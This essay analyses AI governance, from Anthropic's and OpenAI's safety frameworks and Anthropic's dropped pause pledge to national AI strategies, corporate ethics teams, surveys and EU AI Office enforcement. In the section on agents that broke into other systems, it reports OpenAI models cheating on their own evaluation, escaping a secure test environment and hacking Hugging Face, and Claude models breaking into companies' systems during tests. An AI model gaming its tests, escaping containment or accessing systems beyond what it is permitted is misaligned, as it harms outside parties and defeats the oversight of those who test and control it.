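Other companies have changed a product because of their frameworks. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require this, but it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened the security of the model's weights. Two months later, under its own framework, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology. It too added safeguards without definite proof that they were needed.

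These cases are evidence that frameworks are not only for show. The safeguards cost money, and the filters annoy some customers by blocking harmless questions. Both companies also acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. The cases show that a framework can change how a company releases a model, but they don't show that it can stop a release, because neither company held back its product. The companies might also have added some of the filters without a framework, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity.

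Anthropic also changed its rules shortly before it had to apply them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 2.2 to 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. That version narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect the model weights against, so Anthropic met a somewhat easier standard than the one it had previously published. The timing does not prove bad faith, because a company preparing to meet a standard for the first time learns which parts are impractical.

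A stronger example of restraint came in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos system could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them for as little as $50 per attempt. The Future of Life Institute describes it as one of the systems that companies considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It is less clear that the framework was responsible for this restraint, because even a company without one would have had good reasons not to sell such a tool to everyone, including liability for the damage and the reaction of governments.

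### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This was an unusually demanding promise, and many people understood it to apply regardless of what competitors did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

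Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer stops while others continue, the others may take the lead with weaker safeguards, and the world may be no safer. Its new policy therefore separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. Anthropic's own part includes a roadmap for safety work, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviews of those reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

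Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. The version that Stelling and colleagues graded did warn that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

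The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pause pledges, at Anthropic and elsewhere, a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute's index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

Anthropic's written policy allowed revision, and the company revised it openly, so the revision itself did not break the written promise. Anthropic would have broken that promise if it had passed a threshold without adequate protections and continued while the commitment was still in force. A more reasonable complaint is that Anthropic got credit for the stronger promise many people thought it had made, a reading Karnofsky concedes was understandable. For a legislator or an employee who relied on that reading, a withdrawal just before the promise becomes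 hard to keep has much the same effect as a breach.

Anthropic published its reasons at length, which is consistent with an honest update. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But a company that updates its policy should also be able to name something it has learned. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic mainly learned that its competitors had not made the same commitment, a possibility it had already allowed for in its own policy. This gave Anthropic more to lose by pausing, but it did not reduce the dangers that a pause was meant to prevent.

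A withdrawal under rising cost therefore seems the best description. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility, so the promise cost little. By 2026 the company had much more revenue to lose and models close to the levels that worried it. In the calculation with invented figures, a company in this position drops a standard openly if it expects outsiders to notice a pretence, and many people were watching Anthropic. The company had also already spent money on ASL-3, which makes it unlikely that the whole policy was for show from the beginning. The withdrawal could also be an honest update, since managers can sincerely believe that a pause would do no good and still be relieved that they no longer have to consider one.

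The 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. This suggests a common cause. Competition affects all four companies, whereas one company's experience would be less likely to lead them all to the same conclusion at about the same time.

These graders gave Anthropic an overall C+ both before and after the change, and its framework got the highest grade of the nine companies. If Anthropic can drop the best-known promise in the industry without getting a lower grade, other companies have little reason to expect a penalty for dropping theirs.

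By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. A company can keep such a promise indefinitely without doing anything, because the condition may never be met.

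Anthropic's new promises are easier to check because readers can see whether a risk report or outside review has appeared and compare it with what the policy requires. The requirements may keep changing, though. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026, but it publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, which makes changes easier to find.

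## Surveys and interviews in governments and organisations

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of the 135 countries studied. The researchers counted about 200 new frameworks (laws, strategies or sets of guidelines) since the index's first edition in 2024, and about three quarters of these were non-binding. They also recorded whether governments took any action on each subject, so the index measures implementation as well as adoption.

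### What counts as implementation

A researcher in each country answered up to 382 questions, using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and reviewers checked the answers. The questions covered 17 policy subjects, such as children's rights, worker protection and government purchases of AI. Adams and colleagues counted an implementation gap if a government had a framework on a subject but the researcher found no accompanying action.

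Governments had adopted a framework in 42% of all combinations of country and subject. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of those cases, or about 23% of the total. Governments had taken some action in 33% of all cases, so in the remaining 10%, nearly a third of the cases with action, they acted without an adopted framework. Some American police agencies similarly practised community policing without a formal policy on it.

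The 55% is a generous figure because one activity is enough to count. For example, Adams and colleagues credit Brazil with implementation on labour protection because a ministry set up a working group to study AI's effect on jobs and a public institute held a hearing. Neither protects a worker from anything yet. Across the 104 countries with at least one active framework, training was by far the most common of these activities:

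| Activity | Countries |
|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 |
| Standards or certification | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 22 |
| Advisory processes that include outside groups | 16 |

If implementation required an independent oversight body, only about 27% of these countries would qualify.

Other features of the method make governments look worse than they are. The researchers relied on public evidence, so a ministry that does the work but publishes nothing gets no credit. This probably affects poorer countries more, because many of them put fewer records online. The researchers also counted the EU AI Act as a framework for each of the 21 EU countries in the index, but accepted only national activities as implementation, so work by EU institutions did not count. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce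 the Act, less than two months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Some of Europe's gap between adoption and implementation is therefore ordinary delay, and the same must be true of many of the 200 new frameworks elsewhere.

A country's overall score is a poor guide to its AI policy. Government policy makes up 60% of the score, the work of civil society groups 10%, and general conditions such as the rule of law and access to information 30%. Kosovo scored 0 for AI policy, but its scores of 3.08 for civil society and 60.94 for general conditions brought its total to 18.59 out of 100. That put it ahead of more than 30 countries, most of which had done something about AI.

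### Richer and poorer countries

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 66% of cases in developed economies and 45% in developing ones. Lack of capacity could easily explain such a difference, but it explains less convincingly why they found no such evidence in a third of cases in developed economies.

The group of developing economies also includes Saudi Arabia and Singapore, so the 45% is not a figure for poor countries. The regional figures are more informative:

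| Region | Subjects with a framework | Subjects with any government activity |
|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 82% | 74% |
| Europe | 71% | 53% |
| Middle East | 49% | 28% |
| South and Central America | 44% | 29% |
| Asia and Oceania | 41% | 39% |
| Africa | 21% | 15% |
| Caribbean | 13% | 23% |

The last column includes activities on subjects without a framework, so dividing it by the other column gives only an upper limit on implementation. That limit is 74% for Africa and 58% for the Middle East, even though the Middle East includes Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have the money to hire enough officials. African governments mostly lack frameworks, while several rich Gulf states have adopted them but taken little publicly visible action.

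Developing countries have been adopting frameworks quickly. On average, they had frameworks on 4.7 of the 17 subjects in the new edition, up from 2.5 in the first. But 78% of their frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed countries. The EU AI Act accounted for 51 of the 76 recent cases in which a country gained binding rules on a subject.

The gap also varies by subject. Transparency was the most common subject for a framework (58% of countries), but in 60% of those countries there was no evidence that the government had acted on it. Only 18% of countries required their own agencies to disclose which algorithms they use. By contrast, more governments were teaching people about AI than had a framework for doing so.

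This pattern fits adoption for approval, since promising transparency is popular but disclosing information can embarrass a government. But it could also arise because courses are cheaper and quicker to set up than a public register of algorithms. Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation and wrote one of the index's forewords, partly blames funders like himself. He argues that they prefer to pay for literacy campaigns and conferences because their results are easy to measure and they cause less conflict than independent oversight. Donors who support government reform tend to choose training sessions for a similar reason.

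Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), who wrote another foreword, attributes low implementation in developing countries to shortages of money, technical skill and bargaining power. He is well placed to know, but the UNDP helps governments with AI strategies, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't question those strategies.

### African strategies and their budgets

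Matt Andrews, a scholar of government reform, expects governments to adopt reforms as signals when those governments depend on outsiders, when the problem is complex and when outsiders already promote a best practice. AI is a complex problem for any government. Studies of African AI strategies provide some evidence on the other two conditions.

Many African governments depend on outsiders for help with their AI strategies. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that Namibia, Botswana and Zimbabwe were still drafting their strategies, and that progress at this stage often depended on donors or universities. According to Tech Labari's summary of its findings, most countries with finished strategies rely on donors or on general technology budgets that officials can easily divert. Nairametrics' *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (2025)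 reported that Nigeria's strategy has no explicit budget lines and relies on external partners.

Governments can also copy outside models. A working group in Namibia helped carry out an AI readiness assessment designed by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and is now developing the national strategy, according to the International Science Council (2026). The African Union endorsed an AI strategy for the whole continent in July 2024. An analysis by Yilma and Wodajo, cited in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026), found that this strategy borrows frameworks from other regions without adapting them enough to African conditions. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) compares national strategies and finds much the same language about catching up in countries with very different incomes and political systems.

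All of Andrews's conditions are therefore present in at least some countries. This makes signalling likely but doesn't show that it happened, because a government that sincerely wanted to regulate AI would probably also ask donors for money and start from a foreign model.

Kenya is a good test because its government estimated the cost of its AI strategy, at 152 billion shillings over five years, or about 30 billion a year. Kimumwe, writing for the African internet policy organisation CIPESA, found no dedicated funding for the strategy in the 2026/27 budget. Tech Labari had credited Kenya with the largest AI budget in Africa, at $1.1 billion. At recent exchange rates, 152 billion shillings is a little more than that, so the "budget" was probably the government's cost estimate rather than money it had set aside.

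Ministries may be paying for parts of the strategy from their ordinary budgets, and one year's budget can't show what the government will spend over five years. But Kenya's government knew the cost when it adopted the strategy. According to Kimumwe, most other African governments with strategies gave no cost estimate, which makes it harder to hold them to their plans.

Other evidence suggests that these strategies are not only for show. Nigeria has built language models for local languages and set up centres to support AI companies, despite the missing budget lines. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* rated the strategies of Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire as substantive in how they describe institutions, implementation and monitoring. However, good documents are limited evidence of practice, as Mozambique's exemplary budget papers showed.

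African governments may be carrying out the parts of their strategies that promote AI and neglecting the parts that restrain it. Tech Labari gave Ethiopia its joint highest score, citing institutional backing for AI and visible pilot projects, but Ethiopia came ninth among African countries in the global index, which concentrates on protecting people from harm. The strategies mostly promise growth. Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub, and Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. If governments are seeking outside approval, it may be from investors more than donors, and investors have little reason to ask about an oversight body.

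Brazil has a similar imbalance on a much larger budget. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, and less than half of one per cent of that goes to oversight and governance, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). That is at most $21 million. The small share isn't proof of neglect, because regulators cost much less than data centres, but Brazil could afford to spend more on oversight.

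Much of this evidence comes from organisations that want governments to do more and have no reason to overlook a missing budget. Officials have different incentives. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* draws on a workshop in Nairobi for senior officials from 12 countries, organised with the French and British aid agencies. The officials described common difficulties in carrying out their strategies, but they were speaking in front of possible donors and had good reason to attribute those difficulties to a lack of resources.

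### Ethics workers in technology companies

Interviews can show what happens to a policy inside an organisation. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their job was to persuade product teams to look for problems such as racial bias and fix them before release. They described several obstacles:

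- **Little support from the top.** Ethics workers could recommend changes but usually couldn't require them. One former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to defend a team that was holding up somebody else's launch.
- **Launch dates.** Product teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline.
- **Targets.** Companies judged staff by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern who studied whether his company should slow down engagement on its platform had to show that doing nothing would cost more money, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong.
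- **Reorganisations.** The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers relied on personal relationships with product teams, and each reorganisation broke some of them.
- **Personal risk.** One man left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, with nothing to protect him.

Most product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, which makes a deliberate sham less likely at their level. The engineers seem to have ignored advice mainly because it conflicted with their own targets and deadlines. The teams' attitude is weaker evidence about senior managers, who had set those targets and created ethics teams with no authority to stop a launch. Ali and colleagues suggest that managers may have meant the ethics role to be symbolic, but they interviewed few people who could have known.

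Lack of capacity is a poor explanation, because interviewees pointed out that technology companies already had formal checks for privacy and security. A few worked at companies that had begun to do the same for AI, with a compulsory assessment at the start of a project and a committee to review sensitive uses, and they mostly approved. Interviewees agreed that regulation would make senior managers take the work more seriously, especially if it came with fines.

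The sample could distort the results in either direction. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. If companies with the most to hide are the strictest about secrecy, the worst cases are missing. But the researchers told participants that they were interested in barriers, which invites complaints, and frustrated employees may be keener to talk. As a small check that didn't rely on ethics workers' own accounts, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team there. Only one of the six who replied had heard of one.

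### When managers do support the work

If lack of support from managers is the main obstacle, removing it should help. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Its leaders had decided to prepare for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, although none of its products fell under them. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, took 14 requirements from the Act to a workshop, where the developers discussed what they already did and what they should do next.

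The developers found that they already met some requirements. They wanted to meet others anyway, because doing so would improve the product. They gave priority to requirements that helped users or made their own work easier. But they saw it as box-ticking to meet requirements meant to let somebody verify their work.

This is awkward for regulators, because inspectors depend on those records. It also suggests that support from managers isn't enough to make staff take every duty seriously. The result probably makes companies in general look better than they are, since this one had volunteered and already held a certificate for managing AI responsibly. The developers were also talking to the colleague in charge of the rules, so they may have sounded more positive about the rules than they were.

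### Two kinds of failure

*Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviewed earlier research and explained the failures with both kinds of decoupling. Some organisations didn't carry out their responsible AI policies, and others carried them out without getting the intended result. The interviews with ethics workers suggest how each can happen. A company fails to follow its policy if it publishes fairness principles and then launches a product without checking it. When ethics workers recommended software that measures how well a model works for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer or legal standard, and a score alone wouldn't settle what fair treatment is. If a team chooses 80% and moves on, it has followed the procedure without knowing whether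 the product is fair.

The two problems need different remedies. Giving the ethics team power to delay a launch could solve the first, but would do little for the second until somebody decides what the test should measure. Horneber also argues that the people who build AI can push for change or hold it back. This fits the start-up, where developers eagerly adopted some requirements and dismissed others.

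A review of this kind can show that both failures happen, but not how common they are. Researchers who study responsible AI tend to look for organisations that are struggling with it, so the published cases probably overstate how often these efforts fail.

### A test with simulated employees

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to find out where in an organisation a framework stops working. They studied the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many organisations know of it, but earlier research suggests that far fewer have adopted it.

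No real employees took part. Simons and Broniatowski gave the guide to GPT-5.5, a language model, and told it to answer as an employee of a company that lends to consumers. They varied three things:

- the employee's role, from a senior executive to the person responsible for a particular AI system
- the system, which was either a conventional model that scores loan applicants or a chatbot-like assistant for the staff who assess them
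- the problem, which was a poorly justified refusal, a possible disparity between groups of applicants, or staff who had come to rely too much on the system

This made 24 combinations with five answers each, for a total of 120 answers. A language model then scored the answers. An answer had "governance value" if it would help the organisation to notice, decide on or correct a problem.

| Simulated role | Answers with governance value |
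|---|---|
| Senior executive of the whole company | 30 of 30 |
| Executive of one business line | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| Person responsible for the system | 3 of 30 |

All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role and turning the guide into suitable tasks. Only 22 would plausibly have reduced the risk, 17 of them about the scoring model and 5 about the assistant. Simons and Broniatowski think the assistant is harder to govern because the danger depends partly on how staff use it, while a scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a manager can check.

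The scoring rules nearly guaranteed the difference between roles. To get full marks, an answer had to connect the problem to somebody with the authority to act, and the executives already had that authority. The difference resembles the problem that ethics workers described, in which those who see a fault lack the power to fix it, but the experiment mostly confirms that the simulated employees' answers reflected who was in charge.

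Simons and Broniatowski limit their claims to the model's answers, and note that the simulated employees knew their organisation unusually well, so real staff would probably understand less. But a real middle manager can call a colleague, wait a week and try again, while the simulated one could answer only once. GPT-5.5 also learned about offices from what people have written about them, including complaints about powerless middle managers, so the agreement between its answers and the interviews is not independent evidence. The study is more useful as a source of ideas to test on real teams, as Simons and Broniatowski recommend.

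### What executives report

A survey for the American Arbitration Association asked 500 senior legal and executive leaders about the large American and Canadian organisations they worked for. The association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) reports that 70% of these organisations had revenue of at least $1 billion. The association's research arm, the AAA-ICDR Institute, published the results.

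The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap* found that 87% of respondents had formal principles or policies on AI, but only 22% said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% reported a significant gap between policy and practice. Some of the more specific answers help to explain this. While 72% applied their rules when developing and testing a system, only 37% did so when deciding whether it was ready for use, and 44% once it was in use. A third had a clear process for reporting and resolving problems with a system.

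The true share of effective policies could be lower or higher than 22%. People usually exaggerate their own compliance, so an executive who admits that a policy doesn't work is more believable than one who says it does, which suggests a lower share. But the association had a reason to find a gap, because it makes its money from resolving disputes and says it wants to help organisations build AI governance that works. It also reports that 72% of respondents had sought outside guidance or planned to, a finding that benefits anyone who offers such guidance. The answer options may also have lowered the figure, since a respondent whose policy mostly works might reasonably choose "good structures but inconsistent execution" and would then count as a failure in the headline result.

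The association concludes that the failure to put policies into practice "is not a resources problem", because only 6% of respondents chose adequate resources as the main difference between effective governance and the rest. But most of these organisations are very large. If nearly all of them can afford the staff, money won't explain the differences between them, though it could still matter a great deal to a small company or a city agency. The most common answer, at 68%, was close collaboration between legal, technical and business teams, which also takes staff time.

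Of the organisations that used AI extensively, 63% had a clear process for handling problems, compared with 3% of those that used it little. This is consistent with delay, because an organisation may not write such a process until it has had some problems. It could also mean that well-run organisations are quicker both to use AI and to control it. Following the same organisations for a few years would help to separate these explanations.

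Adoption appears much lower in public documents. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined public disclosures by 2,972 companies worldwide. About 44% said they had an AI strategy, but only 13% said it followed a formal governance framework, and 72% reported no assessment of AI's impact.

The 13% and 87% figures are compatible. The executives could count any internal policy, while companies in the 13% had to name a framework publicly, and the global sample includes many kinds of company that the survey left out. Executives also tend to overstate what they do, which raises the survey figure, while public documents omit whatever a company doesn't publish, which lowers the 13%.

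Of the 2,972 companies, 31% claimed in public documents to have an AI training programme, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. Companies have good reason to publicise a good training programme but may prefer to keep security measures private, so not mentioning training is probably stronger evidence of its absence than not mentioning security measures is of theirs.

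## Who enforces AI laws, and with what staff and money

A regulator with legal powers can order a company that hasn't disclosed how it protects its models to do so, but the regulator needs staff who can ask the right questions and understand the answers. The European Union gained these powers over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026.

### How the EU divides the work

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. For example, the AI Office would handle a case against OpenAI over ChatGPT, while a French authority would handle one against a French start-up over a hiring tool built on OpenAI's model.

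The current division of enforcement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act known as the AI Omnibus. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system under the office's control. The office then has four months to tell them whether it will act and, if not, to explain why.

Countries have organised their share of enforcement very differently. France plans to involve 14 existing bodies, while Poland is creating one new body, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*.

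### Sixteen governments miss the deadline

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act. A month later, only seven of the 27 were on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). Germany, France and Italy were among those missing.

In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, Politico counted 16 governments that still had no final authority, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had not chosen one. The Commission confirmed that the other ten had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026). The remaining 11 countries had a final authority.

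The delay already matters because the Act has banned some practices, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, since February 2025. A country without an authority has nobody to enforce those bans against companies the AI Office does not oversee, although data-protection and consumer law may cover some of the same conduct.

Lack of money is one explanation. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and that they were losing their AI experts to companies that paid far more. Such shortages would probably weaken authorities, but they do not explain well why some countries have none, since a government can name an existing regulator at almost no cost, and Austria and Belgium are among the richer countries in the EU.

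Ordinary delay is a better explanation, at least for the ten governments with provisional choices. EU governments are late with many laws unrelated to AI. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* reports that the Commission sent formal warnings to 26 countries over gas-market rules and to all 27 over industrial pollution. By that standard, 16 late governments is not unusual. But the gas and pollution deadlines were recent, while the deadline for naming AI authorities had passed more than a year before.

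The Commission's own choices also affect enforcement. Those warnings are the first step in a procedure that can end in court. The Commission started that procedure over the other laws soon after their deadlines, but in November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking it to do the same over the AI Act. EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), an open letter from 31 civil society groups, had already accused the Commission of cheering governments on as they missed the deadline. The Commission had little reason to take governments to court for being late, because it was about to ask for more time itself. It proposed to postpone part of the Act two months after the letter appeared.

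### The AI Office's staff

The European Commission's AI Office has 36 people in its safety unit, which evaluates advanced models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On any of these counts, about half of the office works in the two units that do most of the enforcement.

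Whether 72 people are enough depends on how many companies they have to watch. Gujarat's pollution regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants, while general-purpose models come from a few dozen companies, and only a handful of those build the most advanced ones. That leaves more than one enforcement official for each company, which few regulators have.

But each case is much harder. An inspector can measure a factory's waste water in an afternoon, whereas officials checking whether a developer has tested a model properly may have to run their own tests on a system that its makers don't fully understand. The Omnibus also gave the office more to supervise. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least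 200 in the two units.

The Commission has asked for more staff, but fewer than it once planned. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 extra posts. By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38, and the EU still had to approve the money in its 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the two units, they would have about 110 staff, still well short of 160.

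The preamble to the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, including enough permanent experts. A preamble explains a law but creates no duties, and this request is also subject to the ordinary budget process. Legislators therefore gave the office new work in July and left the decision on funding it until later. New York City similarly made its consumer agency responsible for enforcing a law on hiring software without giving it new resources.

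### Budget, pay and passports

The EU AI Office had a budget of €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than twice as much, and had about 250 staff by August 2025, though Britain had no comparable AI law for it to enforce. The EU could have matched that budget, so its smaller one reflects its priorities more than a lack of money. The comparison is rough, because the British institute mainly does research, which needs expensive computing.

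More money alone would not have made the office grow much faster, because it could not fill the posts it already had. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but the following July it had 145. Some people may have left in the meantime, and at least two had already moved to the British institute.

*Transformer* describes several obstacles to hiring. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to recruit from all 27 member countries. The British institute could pay more than usual civil service salaries and hire people of nearly any nationality.

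The AI Office's capacity is limited by rules on pay and citizenship that its managers can't change. The EU's governments and institutions make those rules, so the office's apparent shortage of talent is partly a political choice.

### What the office can do

Christoph describes three powers that the office can use in turn:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
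3. It can order the developer to obey the law or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or take it off the market.

A developer under investigation can also offer commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter in return, and the developer would then face a penalty for breaking them.

The largest fine for a developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a developer can also face such a fine for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

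Fines this large should persuade a company to comply even if the chance of a penalty is small, as the earlier calculation with invented figures illustrated. The main weakness is therefore that the company may not believe the Commission will impose them.

### Requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of the content they used to train their models and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

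Developers had been required to publish that summary since August 2025, so more than 30 companies had apparently gone a year without doing so, which anyone could have checked. Some may have had an excuse, because models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The office looked for companies that had published nothing and wrote to them without waiting for a complaint, which New York's consumer agency declined to do.

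The requests seem to have been demanding. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. His firm represents AI developers before the office, so he has seen the change first-hand, but the firm also gains if developers think they need help.

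The European Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and send more requests to those that don't, such as Meta. American regulators offered a similar benefit, an "inspection holiday", only to factories with clean records. The AI Office does not yet have such records for judging AI companies.

### Two companies whose agents broke into other systems

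The first serious test came days before the powers took effect. Two OpenAI models, trying to cheat on their own evaluation, broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

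Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some evidence that the law already affected their behaviour, though they also had good commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a regulator.

By October the Commission was investigating both companies (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Act mainly places duties on developers that put a model on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on the market yet. If the Act doesn't cover such cases, a larger AI Office could do little about them, because only legislators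 or a court could close the gap in the law's wording.

In November the Commission asked both companies further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions all fall under the first of the office's three powers. An open letter to EU leaders that month urged the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter's organisers, which include Pour Demain, also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Reporting in Gujarat became much more honest once somebody re-checked a sample of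 the reports, which supports their case.

### How soon to expect a fine

If the Commission imposes no fines in the first months, that would be weak evidence that it is unwilling to enforce the rules. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023. It opened proceedings against X within months but did not impose its first fine, €120 million against X, until December 2025, 28 months after the rules began to apply. At the same pace, it would first fine a developer of a general-purpose model around the end of 2028.

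The comparison probably makes the AI Office look better than it should. Christoph points out that the team behind the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of competition cases. But the AI Office can learn from that team, and it has fewer companies to deal with. The Digital Services Act also fills some gaps. In January 2026 the Commission used it to investigate X over sexual images made with the AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

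Pressure from Washington could slow the Commission down whatever its budget or staffing. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. The Google case shows that the Commission will still fine an American company under such pressure. But most of the leading AI developers are American, so it will have to decide each time whether a case is worth a dispute with Washington.

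Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an earlier letter calling for active enforcement, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a disaster. This approach fits the finding from Gujarat that inspections achieved more when officials chose where to go. It would make most of the 30 or so companies without published summaries a lower priority.

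### The delay for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to control a medical device. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and pass an assessment before sale. The Omnibus postponed these duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
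| Used in a sensitive area, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
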